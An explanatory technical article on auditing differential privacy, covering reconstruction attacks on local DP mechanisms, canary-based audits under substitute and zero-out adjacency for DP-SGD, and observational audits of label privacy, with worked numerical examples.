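In subset selection (SS), the phone sends a set of ω values, where ω is m/(e^ε + 1) rounded down, but at least 1. The set includes the true value with probability ωe^ε/(ωe^ε + m − ω), and randomly chosen false values fill the remaining places. With eight districts, the phone sends two, and the true one is among them half the time. An attacker who picks one of the two at random is right 25% of the time.

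In optimal unary encoding (OUE), the phone sends m bits, one for each possible value. It sets the true value's bit to 1 with probability ½ and each other bit to 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), which is ¼ here. The attacker picks at random among the values whose bits are 1, or among all the values if no bit is 1, and is right 23.3% of the time.

All three mechanisms use their full ε. Under OUE, for example, the report marks district A but not district B 37.5% of the time if the owner is in A, and 12.5% if she is in B. The ratio is 3, or e^ε. The same comparison for SS also gives 3. The attacker's success rate differs between the mechanisms because it depends on more than this ratio.

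If all m values are equally likely and the attacker has no side knowledge, a guess based on a stand-in's report matches the target's value with probability 1/m. Reconstruction advantage (RAD) is therefore the success rate minus 1/m, which is 17.5 percentage points for GRR, 12.5 for SS and 10.8 for OUE.

### From attack success to ε

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues turned this into an audit. The auditor runs the mechanism many times on known values, attacks every report and measures the RAD (γ). The auditor then looks for the ε at which the largest RAD the theory allows equals γ.

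An auditor who does not know the mechanism needs a bound that holds for every mechanism. Let a_i be the probability that the attacker guesses i when the true value is i.

1. If the truth is some other value j, the attacker still names i with probability at least e^(−ε)·a_i, by the definition of local differential privacy.
2. The probabilities of all the guesses for a given j add up to 1, so a_j + e^(−ε)·(sum of the other a_i) ≤ 1.
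3. Adding these inequalities for all m values of j gives (sum of all a_i) · (1 + (m − 1)e^(−ε)) ≤ m.

The average success rate is therefore at most e^ε/(e^ε + m − 1). This is the older bound for finite lists that Balle and colleagues cited, and GRR reaches it exactly. Subtracting 1/m gives the largest possible γ, and solving for ε gives

e^ε = (1 + γm)/(1 − γm/(m − 1)).

With m = 100 and γ = 0.1, the numerator is 11 and the denominator is 0.899, so e^ε is 12.2 and ε is about 2.50. The formula is simpler in terms of the success rate s = γ + 1/m:

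e^ε = (m − 1) · s/(1 − s).

In the example, the attacker is right 11% of the time. The odds of a correct guess are 0.11/0.89, and multiplying them by 99 gives 12.2 again.

An auditor who knows the mechanism can use its own formula for the highest RAD. For SS this is (pm − ω)/(mω), where p is the probability that the set includes the true value. For OUE it is

γ = (e^ε − 1)/(2m) · [1 − (e^ε/(1 + e^ε))^(m−1)].

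This has no simple inverse, so Guerra-Balboa and colleagues solve it numerically.

### The comparison with LDP Auditor

They tested the method on two sets of location data. The Porto data has 83 million location reports, which they matched to 3,052 places on a road map of the city centre. The Geolife data has 25 million, matched to 5,356 places in central Beijing. The audit treated all places as equally likely, and the three mechanisms treat all values alike, so the number of places was the only feature of the data that affected the results. The experiment tests how well the method recovers ε when the list of possible places is long. It does not show how easily someone could locate a real resident of Porto, since some streets are much busier than others.

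The audit used about a million reports for each estimate, or about 330 for each place in Porto. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues repeated it five times and compared it with LDP Auditor, an earlier tool from Arcolezi and Gambs's *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2023). Arcolezi co-wrote both papers.

LDP Auditor works like the membership audit described earlier and uses the same Clopper–Pearson limits, but it compares two values instead of two datasets. It randomises each value a million times and attacks every report. A false positive means that the attacker guesses the first value when the true value is the second. The audit gives a lower bound on ε with 99% confidence.

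For GRR and SS, the RAD-based estimates followed the true ε almost perfectly over the whole range tested, while LDP Auditor's estimates stopped rising near 12.25. The number of trials sets this ceiling. Even if the attacker makes no mistakes in a million trials, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about six per million, so the largest ε the tool can report is about ln(1/0.000006), or 12.0. Arcolezi and Gambs give the ceiling as 12.025 for a million trials and 7.42 for ten thousand. The two mechanisms hit the same ceiling because SS becomes identical to GRR at high ε. For the Porto data, this happens once ε exceeds about 7.3, when SS sends only one place.

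Few systems use an ε above 12 for a single report, but repeated reports can easily add up to more. If a phone sends the same value 250 times with fresh noise and ε = 0.75 each time, the total guarantee is only ε = 187.5. Arcolezi and Gambs simulated attacks on repeated reports and found that, with at least 250 reports and ε of at least 0.75 per report, every mechanism they tested with pure ε-local privacy except GRR reached the tool's ceiling. They describe a substantial gap between the theoretical total and the measured leakage, but once the estimate reaches 12, the tool cannot show how much of the remaining gap is real. The Chrome and Windows systems avoid this build-up of privacy loss by storing and reusing randomised answers.

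### Why unary encoding is harder to audit

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues' estimates for OUE were also closer to the true ε than LDP Auditor's, but they became less accurate in a range the paper gives as ε ≤ 9. This is probably a misprint for ε ≥ 9, because the paper's explanation applies only to large values of ε.

As ε grows, false bits become rare, but the phone still sets the true bit only half the time. The rest of the time, the report is almost always all zeros and the attacker has to guess at random. RAD therefore never exceeds (m − 1)/(2m), just under one half, however large ε is.

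The curve is then so flat that a small error in the measured RAD causes a large error in ε. With 3,052 places, the formula gives a RAD of 49.52% at ε = 12 and 49.92% at ε = 14. With a million reports, the standard error is 0.05 percentage points. If the true ε is 14, an error of that size moves the estimate to 13.4 or 15.6, and if the measured RAD is 0.07 points too high, it is above the maximum and no ε fits it.

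The limitation that Guerra-Balboa and colleagues call inherent to auditing OUE comes from using the success rate. An auditor can still estimate ε from the bits for false values. At ε = 14, a million reports contain about three billion of these bits, and roughly 2,500 of them are 1s. Counting those 1s would give ε to within a few hundredths, provided that the software treats all bits for false values alike.

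Guerra-Balboa and colleagues also conclude that OUE protects against reconstruction much better than GRR or SS at the same ε. This holds when all the places are equally likely, but the ranking can reverse when the attacker has side knowledge. Suppose ε = 1 and the attacker has narrowed someone's location to two of the 3,052 places, both equally likely. Under GRR, the report is nearly always some third place, and the attacker guesses correctly 50.03% of the time. Under OUE, the attacker can compare the bits for the two places and guesses correctly 61.6% of the time. GRR protects this person better until ε reaches about 8.

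### How much of the improvement is real

The RAD-based estimates have no confidence intervals. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues present this as an advantage because the Clopper–Pearson limits lower LDP Auditor's estimates, but those limits also make its result a lower bound. A RAD-based estimate will often be slightly above the true value by chance, so an estimate of 2.05 for a mechanism with a stated ε of 2 doesn't show that anything is wrong. The standard deviation over five repetitions gives some idea of the uncertainty but doesn't make the estimate a bound.

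An auditor can fix this for the black-box formula, which holds for every mechanism, by replacing s with its lower confidence limit. The estimates can still go much higher than LDP Auditor's. If all of a million guesses about the Porto places were right, the error rate would be below 4.6 per million with 99% confidence, and ε would be at least 20.3. This is higher than LDP Auditor's 12 because the calculation divides the possible errors among 3,051 wrong places, whereas LDP Auditor has to allow for all of them falling on one. The higher ceiling is a real improvement, but it comes mainly from testing every value, so the auditor could get most of it while keeping the confidence limits. Even without those limits, the estimates have a ceiling, because the formula divides by zero if the attacker makes no mistakes. With a million reports, this would start to happen often at an ε of around 22.

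For SS and OUE, the improvement comes instead from formulas written for those mechanisms, which assume that the software implements them correctly. In the eight-district example, an attacker facing SS names the true district 25% of the time and any particular wrong one 10.7% of the time. Even with unlimited reports, LDP Auditor would therefore estimate ε as ln(25/10.7), or 0.85, when the true value is 1.10. For OUE it would give 0.76. The black-box formula gives the same two estimates, because the wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other districts, so only the mechanism-specific formulas recover 1.10.

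This assumption is a problem for an auditor looking for bugs. Arcolezi and Gambs found one in pure-LDP, a Python package. Its unary encoding first set every bit, including the true one, to 1 with the probability meant for false bits. It then set the true bit to 1 with the correct probability but did not reset it to 0 otherwise, so the true bit was 1 too often. The package's developer has since fixed the error.

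For OUE, this bug raises the privacy loss from ε to ln(e^ε + 2), so software with a stated ε of 1 has a true ε of 1.55. The table shows what different audits of the faulty code would find with eight districts and unlimited reports.

| Method | Estimate of ε |
|---|---|
| LDP Auditor, or the black-box formula | 0.98 |
| The formula for OUE | 1.41 |
| How often reports mark A but not B, when the truth is A and when it is B | 1.55 |

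The first method misses the bug, which agrees with Arcolezi and Gambs's finding that LDP Auditor detected it only when the stated ε was below 1. The formula for OUE does show an error, because correct code would give an estimate of 1. But its estimate is not the true ε, since the faulty program is no longer OUE. An auditor can therefore use a mechanism-specific formula as a consistency check, but can't rely on its estimate when the check fails.

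The last method gives the right answer without assuming anything about the code. It compares the probabilities of one event under two inputs, so an auditor can use Clopper–Pearson limits to get a valid lower bound. It also gives the exact ε for correct implementations of SS and OUE. Arcolezi and Gambs had suggested that LDP Auditor's low estimates might mean that some mechanisms' theoretical guarantees were loose. The guarantees for SS and OUE are exact, and the estimates were low because the attacker's guess discards part of the report.

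Averaging over all values can also hide a bug that affects only a few of them. Suppose a program runs GRR on the 3,052 Porto places at ε = 8 but always reports one place truthfully. Its true ε is infinite, yet the attacker's average success rate rises by only 0.02 percentage points, less than the standard error. LDP Auditor would also miss the bug unless that place happened to be one of its two test values. Checking each place separately could reveal the bug, because the attacker would be right in all 330 or so reports for that place but in only about half of the reports for any other place.

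The black-box formula is the right choice when the auditor can query the software but does not know or trust how it works. The auditor has to choose the test values uniformly at random and count only exact guesses as correct, which suits categories such as diagnoses or places. If the guarantee allows δ > 0, the formula becomes e^ε = (m − 1)(s − δ)/(1 − s). Using a confidence limit for s gives a valid lower bound on ε for any mechanism, even if the attack is poor, but the bound may be far below the true ε for a mechanism such as OUE.

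## Audits that replace a record instead of removing it

Local differential privacy compares two possible values of the same person's record, so its ε describes how well the value is hidden. Most libraries for training models calculate ε for a different comparison. Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, compares training sets with and without a person's record (add/remove adjacency), so its ε limits how well an attacker can tell whether the record was in the training data.

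A patient's employer may already know that her record was in the training data and be trying to work out which of two versions was used. Substitute adjacency covers this comparison. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers overestimate the protection when they read an add/remove ε as a limit on this attacker, and it presents audits to test the difference between the two guarantees.

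### Converting one guarantee into the other

Let D contain one version of her record, D′ the other, and D⁻ neither. D and D′ are two add/remove steps apart, so the definition applies twice:

P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D⁻) ∈ E] + δ
≤ e^ε · (e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ) + δ
= e^(2ε) · P[M(D′) ∈ E] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

Any mechanism that is (ε, δ)-differentially private under add/remove adjacency is (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-differentially private under substitute adjacency. In the other direction, a substitute guarantee usually implies an add/remove guarantee with the same parameters. As Steinke explains in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022), replacing a record with an empty one amounts to removing it, so this holds if the mechanism accepts empty records.

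Converting an add/remove guarantee to a replacement guarantee increases δ as well as ε, which is easy to overlook. For example, ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ becomes ε = 8.8 at a δ about 80 times larger.

This conversion has to hold for every mechanism, so we can get a tighter bound if we know which mechanism was used. With Gaussian noise, the worst substitution doubles μ, as in the earlier example of a target who contributes either +1 or −1. The table shows the effect on ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

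| μ, add/remove | ε, add/remove | μ, substitute | ε, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 2 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 4 | 24.4 |

With δ held fixed, switching from add/remove to replacement more than doubles ε. Pradhan and colleagues found the same for DP-SGD, especially with high sampling rates and little noise. This is consistent with the general conversion, which doubles ε but also increases δ. To reach δ = 10⁻⁵ after the conversion, a developer with μ = 1 would have to start from an add/remove pair with a much smaller δ, and would get ε ≈ 11 instead of the exact 10.0.

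The conversion can be much looser than that when DP-SGD uses small random batches. Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition*, proved what the worst case is under Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently with probability q. One dataset holds a +1 and otherwise zeros, and the other holds a −1 and otherwise zeros. With the clipping bound scaled to 1, the attacker has to distinguish

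(1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²) from (1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(−1, σ²)

at each step. Replacing the zeros with real records cannot help the attacker, because it only adds a random amount to the output that the attacker could have added without seeing the data. Earlier accountants had already used this pair of distributions, but Lebeda and colleagues knew of no formal proof that it was the right one.

Over many steps at a low sampling rate, the trade-off curves for both adjacencies become approximately Gaussian, with

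μ ≈ q√T · √(e^(1/σ²) − 1) under add/remove adjacency, and
μ ≈ q√T · √(2e^(1/σ²) − 2e^(−1/σ²)) under substitute adjacency.

The value of μ under substitute adjacency is twice the add/remove value when σ is large, but only 1.65 times that value at σ = 1. So if μ is 1 under add/remove adjacency and σ is 1, the substitute ε is about 7.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵, whereas the general conversion from add/remove to substitute adjacency still gives 11.

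### Swapping a record for a canary

An audit under substitute adjacency works like the membership audit described earlier, except that it replaces the target record instead of removing it. The auditor picks a target record z and prepares a canary z′ to replace it. Before each training run, the auditor flips a coin to choose which of the two to include with the rest of the data, and the attacker has to guess which one was included.

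The leak is greatest when the gradients of z and z′ both have the maximum permitted length C and point in opposite directions. Pradhan and colleagues tried five canaries, some of which meet this condition exactly and others only approximately.

| Canary | What changes | What the attacker sees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted dataset | Gradient of +C or −C, and all other gradients are zero | The sum of the noisy gradients | Log-likelihood ratio |
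| Crafted gradient | Gradient of +C or −C in one parameter, among real data | The model after a given step | Change in that parameter since the start |
| Crafted input | The input, with the same label | The model after a given step | Logit for z minus logit for z′ |
| Mislabelled record | The label, with the same input | The model after a given step | Logit for z minus logit for z′ |
| Natural record | The whole record | The model after a given step | Logit for z minus logit for z′ |

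(A logit is the raw score a classifier gives a label before turning its scores into probabilities.)

With the crafted dataset, the attacker can calculate the optimal score from the available information. If k of the T batches included the target, the sum of the gradients follows N(kC, Tσ²C²) for z and N(−kC, Tσ²C²) for z′. The attacker does not know k, so they average each density over the binomial distribution of k before taking the ratio. Summing the gradients removes the information about which steps used the target, but no information is lost if every step uses the whole dataset.

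To craft the gradient, the auditor first does a trial run to find the parameter that moves least during training. Other records add little to the signal in that parameter. An attacker would need to control gradients directly to do this, which is possible in federated learning.

The last three canaries require control only over a record. The auditor trains a reference model without privacy and targets a record about which that model is least confident. For the crafted canary, the auditor starts with a blank input and adjusts it until its gradient points as far as possible away from the target's. A second term in the optimisation keeps the two gradients similar in size, but it also pulls them towards each other, which may weaken the canary. For the mislabelled canary, the auditor tries every label and keeps the one whose gradient is most opposed to the target's. For the natural canary, the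 auditor does a similar search through real records not used for training. These attackers know the target, the data distribution, the model's architecture, the training settings and the sampling rate, but not the clipping bound.

If the hospital's model predicts diagnoses, the mislabelled canary is closest to the patient's situation, because her two possible records differ only in the diagnosis. It is still a kind of worst case, because the auditor chose the person and the alternative label to make the two records easy to tell apart.

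### Which canaries exceed the add/remove figure

Pradhan and colleagues started with the crafted dataset, using 500 training steps and 25,000 runs per estimate. The measured ε was above the add/remove accountant's figure and close to the substitute accountant's. The general conversion gave a higher limit than the substitute accountant, as expected.

They then audited three kinds of model trained on real data:

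- an image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, with its last layer fine-tuned on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs
- a linear classifier on top of the language model Sentence-BERT, fine-tuned on 5,000 sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset)
- a small network trained from scratch on 50,000 shopping records (Purchase100).

For each estimate they trained 2,500 models, half with z and half with z′, and they repeated the audit three times for the image classifier. All guarantees used δ = 10⁻⁵. The table compares the measured ε with the two accountants' figures.

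| Model | Crafted gradient | Crafted input, mislabelled and natural records |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | Above add/remove, closest to substitute | Above add/remove at high sampling rates |
| SST-2, fine-tuned | Above add/remove, close to substitute | Can exceed add/remove, but well short of substitute |
| Purchase100, from scratch | Above add/remove, close to substitute | Not above add/remove |

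In one CIFAR-10 setting, every step used all the data and the substitute guarantee was ε = 10. Add/remove accounting would give ε = 4.4 for the same models (the middle row of the earlier table). The best attacker choosing between two equally likely versions of a record could be right 84% of the time. Someone who mistook the add/remove value μ = 1 for a substitute guarantee would expect at most 69%.

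The measurements rely on the assumption that the trade-off curve is Gaussian. For an ideal attack in this setting, 2,500 models would typically yield a lower bound of about 9 with that assumption, but only 3 to 3.5 without it. Because 3 to 3.5 is below 4.4, an audit without the assumption would not have detected any excess. The assumption holds here because the curve is Gaussian with full batches and a constant gradient. At low sampling rates it is an approximation, so the excess is less certain.

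The canaries also became less effective at low sampling rates, since the model trained on them less often. At the lowest rate, 1 in 16, the estimates were still rising when the auditors reached 2,500 models, so the true leakage was probably higher than they measured.

Crafted inputs and natural records were the most fragile canaries. They worked less well with a higher clipping bound C, which comes with more noise, and when training lasted 2,500 steps instead of 500 with the same total privacy budget. All three record-based canaries were sensitive to the learning rate. The crafted gradient barely depended on the clipping bound because its length was always exactly C, while a real record's gradient changes as the model learns and may shrink well below C.

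On Purchase100, add/remove privacy sufficed against the canaries Pradhan and colleagues tried, which only change a record. They conclude that it "does suffice" against canaries of this kind, but random initialisation and a different optimiser weakened their attacks, and a better canary might succeed. The crafted gradient shows that the training procedure can leak almost as much as the substitute accountant allows, but how much it leaks about an ordinary shopping record is unknown.

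Fine-tuning is arguably the more important case because developers with little sensitive data often get better accuracy by starting from a publicly pre-trained model. They also tend to use large batches, which suit DP-SGD. Both choices made the record-based canaries more effective. The canaries had no noticeable effect on test accuracy, so a developer would not spot one by checking the model's accuracy.

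### Why this breaks no theorem

Pradhan and colleagues describe their results as violations of add/remove guarantees, but DP-SGD and its privacy proof are not faulty. The add/remove theorem limits how well anyone can distinguish D from D⁻, whereas the attacker in this audit tries to distinguish D from D′. For that comparison, the theorem guarantees only the weaker parameters from the conversion above, and the measured values were consistent with the substitute accountant's limit. A membership audit of the same models should stay below the add/remove ε.

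An add/remove guarantee also limits attribute inference without any conversion. The general bound 1 − f(κ) works with the add/remove curve, and it was exact in the earlier example of opposite contributions.

The substitute curve matters more for an attacker who acts only on strong evidence. Suppose an insurer wants to know which patients have HIV rather than diabetes and accepts being wrong about 1% of those with diabetes. If μ is 2 under substitute adjacency, the insurer could identify up to 37% of the patients with HIV. Using the add/remove value of 1 here would wrongly suggest a limit of 9%.

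### Zero-out adjacency

Some papers report ε under a third definition, zero-out adjacency, which resembles substitute adjacency but protects much less. Two datasets are zero-out neighbours if one record in the first is replaced in the second by a blank record, whose gradient is always zero. The datasets have the same size, as under substitute adjacency, but a record's contribution can change only from +1 to 0, whereas substitute adjacency also allows a change from +1 to −1. The sensitivity of a sum of clipped gradients is therefore 1 under zero-out adjacency and 2 under substitute adjacency, as Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*.

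For DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, the zero-out ε equals the add/remove ε. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) describe the blank as a "ghost" record. They needed zero-out adjacency to compare Poisson sampling with shuffling, in which the program shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size. Their shuffled version cannot handle adding or removing a record because the number of records must equal the batch size times the number of batches. Substitute adjacency would have worked for shuffling, but comparing the resulting ε with an add/remove ε for Poisson sampling would have been unfair.

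Zero-out adjacency is still common in theoretical work on DP-SGD. Both *Less Random, More Private* (2026), which looks for the best way to choose batches, and *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) use it to analyze random batches. It is a sensible choice for studying membership when the size of the dataset is public. For the patient, though, it compares a dataset containing her diagnosis with one in which her record is blank. Changing her diagnosis from diabetes to HIV takes two steps, as it does under add/remove adjacency. A reader who assumes that ε covers any replacement because zero-out adjacency replaces one record with another will make the mistake that Pradhan and colleagues warn about.

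### Does the 2026 "corrected analysis" change this?

Under add/remove adjacency, neighbouring datasets differ in size by one, so the size of the dataset is private. DP-SGD normally divides the noisy sum of gradients by the expected batch size, Nq, where N is the dataset size and q is the sampling rate. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, show that this division can leak membership in a way the standard analysis ignores.

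Suppose one dataset has four records and its neighbour has five. Dividing by 5q instead of 4q makes the noise in every coordinate 20% smaller. An attacker who knows the other gradients can estimate the spread of the noise across all the coordinates, to within half a percent when there are about 26,000 parameters. The attacker can then tell the datasets apart without detecting the target's gradient. Wang and colleagues confirmed the effect on real training code, but only for single steps and datasets of four or five records.

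The effect is much smaller for large datasets, though it can accumulate over many steps. By a rough calculation, with 60,000 records and 1.5 million parameters, one step leaks about as much as a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 0.03. A thousand steps would raise μ to about 0.9 for an attacker who sees every update.

None of this affects the substitution audits. D and D′ have the same number of records, so DP-SGD divides by the same Nq for both. Dividing by a known constant reveals nothing, and Wang and colleagues use the same argument to show that the standard guarantee holds whenever both neighbours have the same divisor. Some programs instead divide by the actual size of each random batch, which varies, so the argument does not automatically cover them. The correction therefore concerns add/remove guarantees for which the dataset's size is meant to be secret. The employer in our example already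 knows that the patient is in the dataset, so they gain nothing from learning its size.

### What to state alongside ε

A developer who publishes ε should say which adjacency relation it is based on. If the aim is to protect attributes, the developer should compute ε with an accountant for substitute adjacency. Pradhan and colleagues have released one for DP-SGD with Poisson sampling. It also helps to say whether a "record" means one training example or everything a person contributed, and whether the dataset's size is public.

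If a program uses random batches of a fixed size, adding the target to a batch pushes another record out, so the sum can change by 2 even under add/remove adjacency. Poisson sampling leaves the other records in place. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Lebeda and colleagues calculated an ε of 0.96 with Poisson sampling and 15.26 with fixed-size batches. Many programs shuffle the data or use fixed-size batches but report the ε for Poisson sampling.

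For fixed-size batches under substitute adjacency, Lebeda and colleagues could not find the exact ε because a record's gradient can change direction during training. The original record might be easy to notice at one step and its replacement at the next, and with some kinds of noise this mixture is worse for privacy than having the same record stand out every time. They conjecture that Gaussian noise does not have this problem, but for now privacy accountants can give only an upper bound on ε.

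They recommend publishing the noise multiplier, sampling rate, number of steps and sampling method, which let anyone recalculate ε for another adjacency or with a better accountant. A reader who has only an add/remove ε of 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ must use the general conversion, which increases δ 80-fold.

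## Auditing the privacy of labels and single sensitive columns

Sometimes only one column of a record is secret. An advertising company may know which advert a person clicked, on which website and when, but not whether she then bought the product. *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that Google proposed for its Chrome browser, which reports such purchases only with noise. Advertising companies can combine the noisy reports with what they know about each click to train a model that predicts future purchases.

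The column that a model learns to predict is the label, and the other columns are the features. A mechanism satisfies ε-label differential privacy (label DP) if

P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ E]

for every event E and every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in the label of one record. This is substitute adjacency restricted to one column, and it gives the features no protection at all. If the hospital's model predicts diagnoses, label DP limits what the employer can learn about the patient's diagnosis from its training. If the model instead uses her diagnosis to predict how long she will stay, the diagnosis is a feature and label DP does not cover it.

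A model can satisfy label DP with a very small ε and still let an attacker guess most of the training labels. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (2022) demonstrates this with an attack that uses the model's prediction for a record as the guess. The attack succeeded on image data at ε = 0.1. The attack is imputation, because an accurate model predicts labels equally well for people whose records it never used.

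In an early audit of label privacy, Malek and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by inserting canaries with random binary labels, according to *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026). Nobody can predict a random label from the features, so the baseline is exactly one half and the usual formulas for membership audits apply. But the auditor has to change the training data, and too many random labels can make the model worse.

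### How much a released label adds to a good guess

Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared randomised response, applied to each binary label, with label aggregation. Label aggregation, which some advertising systems from Google and Apple use, sorts the records at random into bags of k and publishes only the share of positive labels in each bag. It adds no noise and has no differential privacy guarantee, so ε cannot be used to compare the two methods.

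Their additive measure is the success rate of the best attacker who sees the features and the release, minus that of the best attacker who sees only the features. Both attackers already know how labels depend on features in the population, so imputation cancels out. Suppose a person's features imply a probability η that her label is 1, and let π = 1/(1 + e^ε) be the probability of a flip. For randomised response, the additive advantage is then

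min(η, 1 − η) − π,

or zero if this is negative. At ε = 1, π is 26.9%. If η is 50%, the attacker gains 23.1 percentage points. If η is 3%, as it might be for a purchase, the attacker gains nothing. A report of a purchase raises the probability from 3% to only 7.8%, so "no purchase" remains the best guess.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues compare this formula with an older limit that depends only on ε and allows a gain of 46 points at ε = 1. On one of their datasets, the actual gain was 0.095 points. Part of the difference arises because the older limit is the total variation, while the bound on reconstruction advantage (RAD) implies that the gain for a binary label is at most half of that. The rest arises because most labels in that dataset were too predictable for a noisy report to change the best guess.

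The multiplicative measure is the change in the log odds of the label. Under randomised response, its absolute value is ε whatever the features. Under aggregation it can be infinite, because a bag in which all labels are the same reveals every one of them. If bags contain eight people who each buy with probability 3%, about 78% of the bags contain no purchase, so most people's labels become certain. The additive advantage is still almost zero, because the attacker would have guessed "no purchase" anyway.

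Busa-Fekete and colleagues acknowledge that their measures treat both labels alike, although few people would mind an attacker knowing that they bought nothing. With balanced labels, bags in which everyone has the same label are rarer, at about 0.8% of bags of eight, but half of them reveal that all eight people have the sensitive label. A large advertising system may create billions of bags, so 0.8% could be millions of bags.

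They then trained models on the released labels of two real datasets. Higgs, from particle physics, has fairly balanced labels, while KDD12, which covers clicks, has very unbalanced ones. Randomised response gave the best accuracy for a given multiplicative advantage, even though they used the 98th percentile of that measure to exclude infinite values. The mechanisms performed about equally well by the additive measure. Aggregation therefore had no clear benefit to offset its lack of a guarantee.

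These measures combine formulas for each mechanism with label probabilities estimated by a separate classifier. They describe the mechanism's design, so they would not reveal a bug in the code. They also give no lower bound on the ε of a trained model and would be wrong for an attacker with extra information about the target.

### An audit that leaves the training data alone

Kalemaj and colleagues, who work at Meta, wanted to audit any label-DP training method without changing the training data. Their audit works as follows.

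1. Train the model on the real data as usual.
2. For each record in the audit, draw a substitute label at random, using an estimate of how probable each label is given the record's features.
3. Flip a coin to decide whether to show the attacker the real label or the substitute.
4. Let the attacker use the model to guess which one it is, or abstain.

The estimate in step 2 comes from a separate reference model trained on other data. A company that updates its model regularly can use an earlier version as the reference, so the audit requires no extra training. Every training record can serve as a canary.

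The audit assumes that the reference gives the right label probabilities. If it does, the real label and the substitute come from the same distribution, and the only difference is that the model was trained on one of them. An attacker without the model is then right half the time, however predictable the labels are. Kalemaj and colleagues call the audit "observational" because the auditor relies on an assumption about the data instead of intervening, as in an observational study.

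The attacker computes a score for each record. Let M(y) be the probability that the audited model gives to the displayed label y, and M′(y) the probability that the reference gives to it. The score is

(M(y) − M′(y)) · (1 − M′(y))².

The first factor is positive if training led the model to assign this label a higher probability than the reference does, which suggests that the label is real. The second factor gives more weight to labels to which the reference assigns a low probability. The attacker guesses only on the records with the highest absolute scores.

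### From correct guesses to a bound on ε

If the model has ε-label DP with δ = 0 and the reference is exact, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The number of correct guesses is then distributed, at best, like the number of heads from a coin with that bias. An auditor rules out every ε for which that many correct guesses would be too unlikely. If the attacker makes 1,000 guesses and 750 are right, the simple estimate of ε is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, and the 95% confidence lower bound is about 0.98.

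The audit compares the real label with a random draw, whereas label DP compares any two labels. A guarantee for every pair also holds for the average over draws, so the result is a valid lower bound on the label-DP ε, though it can be a weak one. For randomised response at ε = 1, if both labels are equally likely for everyone, the attacker's most reliable guesses are right 65% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of only 0.62. The score favours improbable labels because success can approach the maximum of 73% for ε = 1 when the displayed label is very improbable.

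Kalemaj and colleagues tested the method on randomised response with a million simulated records. When the attacker guessed on 0.1% of them, the bounds were close to the true ε for values between 1 and 4. At lower values the audit overestimated ε, which they attribute to the high variance of so few guesses. But a valid 95% bound should exceed the true value at most 5% of the time. Their 100 repetitions drew new substitutes but kept the same noisy labels, so one unlucky draw of noise could have affected them all. The audit no longer overestimated ε when the attacker guessed on 1% of the records.

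### Results for photographs and advertising

For CIFAR-10, they treated the class of each photograph as the secret label. They trained the reference on half of the 50,000 training images and the audited model on the other half, and used 10,000 canaries. The table shows the measured ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Training method | No privacy | Stated ε = 10 | Stated ε = 1 | Test accuracy at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
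| LP-1ST | 2.13 | 2.02 | 0.43 | 60.4% |
| LP-1ST, prior from other data | 2.26 | 1.86 | 0.90 | 87.9% |
| PATE-FM | 2.42 | 2.22 | 0.79 | 91.3% |
| ALIBI | 2.53 | 2.18 | 0.67 | 66.9% |

LP-1ST applies randomised response, but only among the labels that are most likely under a prior. PATE-FM trains several teacher models on separate sets of labels and combines their predictions with noise. ALIBI adds Laplace noise to the labels and then infers which labels were probably the true ones.

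The audit barely distinguishes a guarantee of ε = 10 from no guarantee. The same attack yields a measurement of 2.02 for a model with a stated ε of 10 and only 2.13 for a model with no protection, so the first result does not show that the true ε is near 2. At ε = 1 the measurements are clearly lower.

The second dataset, from the advertising company Criteo, records whether people clicked on adverts, which happened about 3% of the time. The reference was trained on one day's data and the audited models on the next day's. The attacker saw 200,000 canaries. The table gives the range across the training methods. Log loss measures how far predicted probabilities are from the actual outcomes, and lower is better.

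| Stated ε | Measured ε | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1.31–1.60 | 0.130 |
| 8 | 1.26–1.48 | 0.130–0.151 |
| 4 | 1.04–1.28 | 0.123–0.156 |
| 2 | 0.52–0.75 | 0.156–0.207 |
| 1 | 0.34–0.61 | 0.171–0.362 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.527–0.680 |

A model that gave every advert a 3% chance of a click would have a log loss of about 0.135. At ε = 2 and below, the private models leaked little, but every one of them had a higher log loss than that.

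A membership attack on the same models gave similar results on both datasets. On a third dataset, of tweets labelled positive or negative, the label audit measured 2.34 for an unprotected model. Two membership attacks measured 0.72 and 2.52.

Kalemaj and colleagues' figures in both tables assume a Gaussian trade-off curve, as the substitution audits do, although LP-1ST and ALIBI do not use Gaussian noise. If the attacker guesses on 1% of the records, a success rate that gives ε = 2 under this assumption gives only about ε = 1.5 without it.

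They also tried 100 different numbers of guesses and reported the highest ε, which weakens the stated confidence. This mattered less here than in the audits that Dorseuil and colleagues recomputed. Fixing the number of guesses at 1% of the records lowered the CIFAR-10 figures by at most 0.18.

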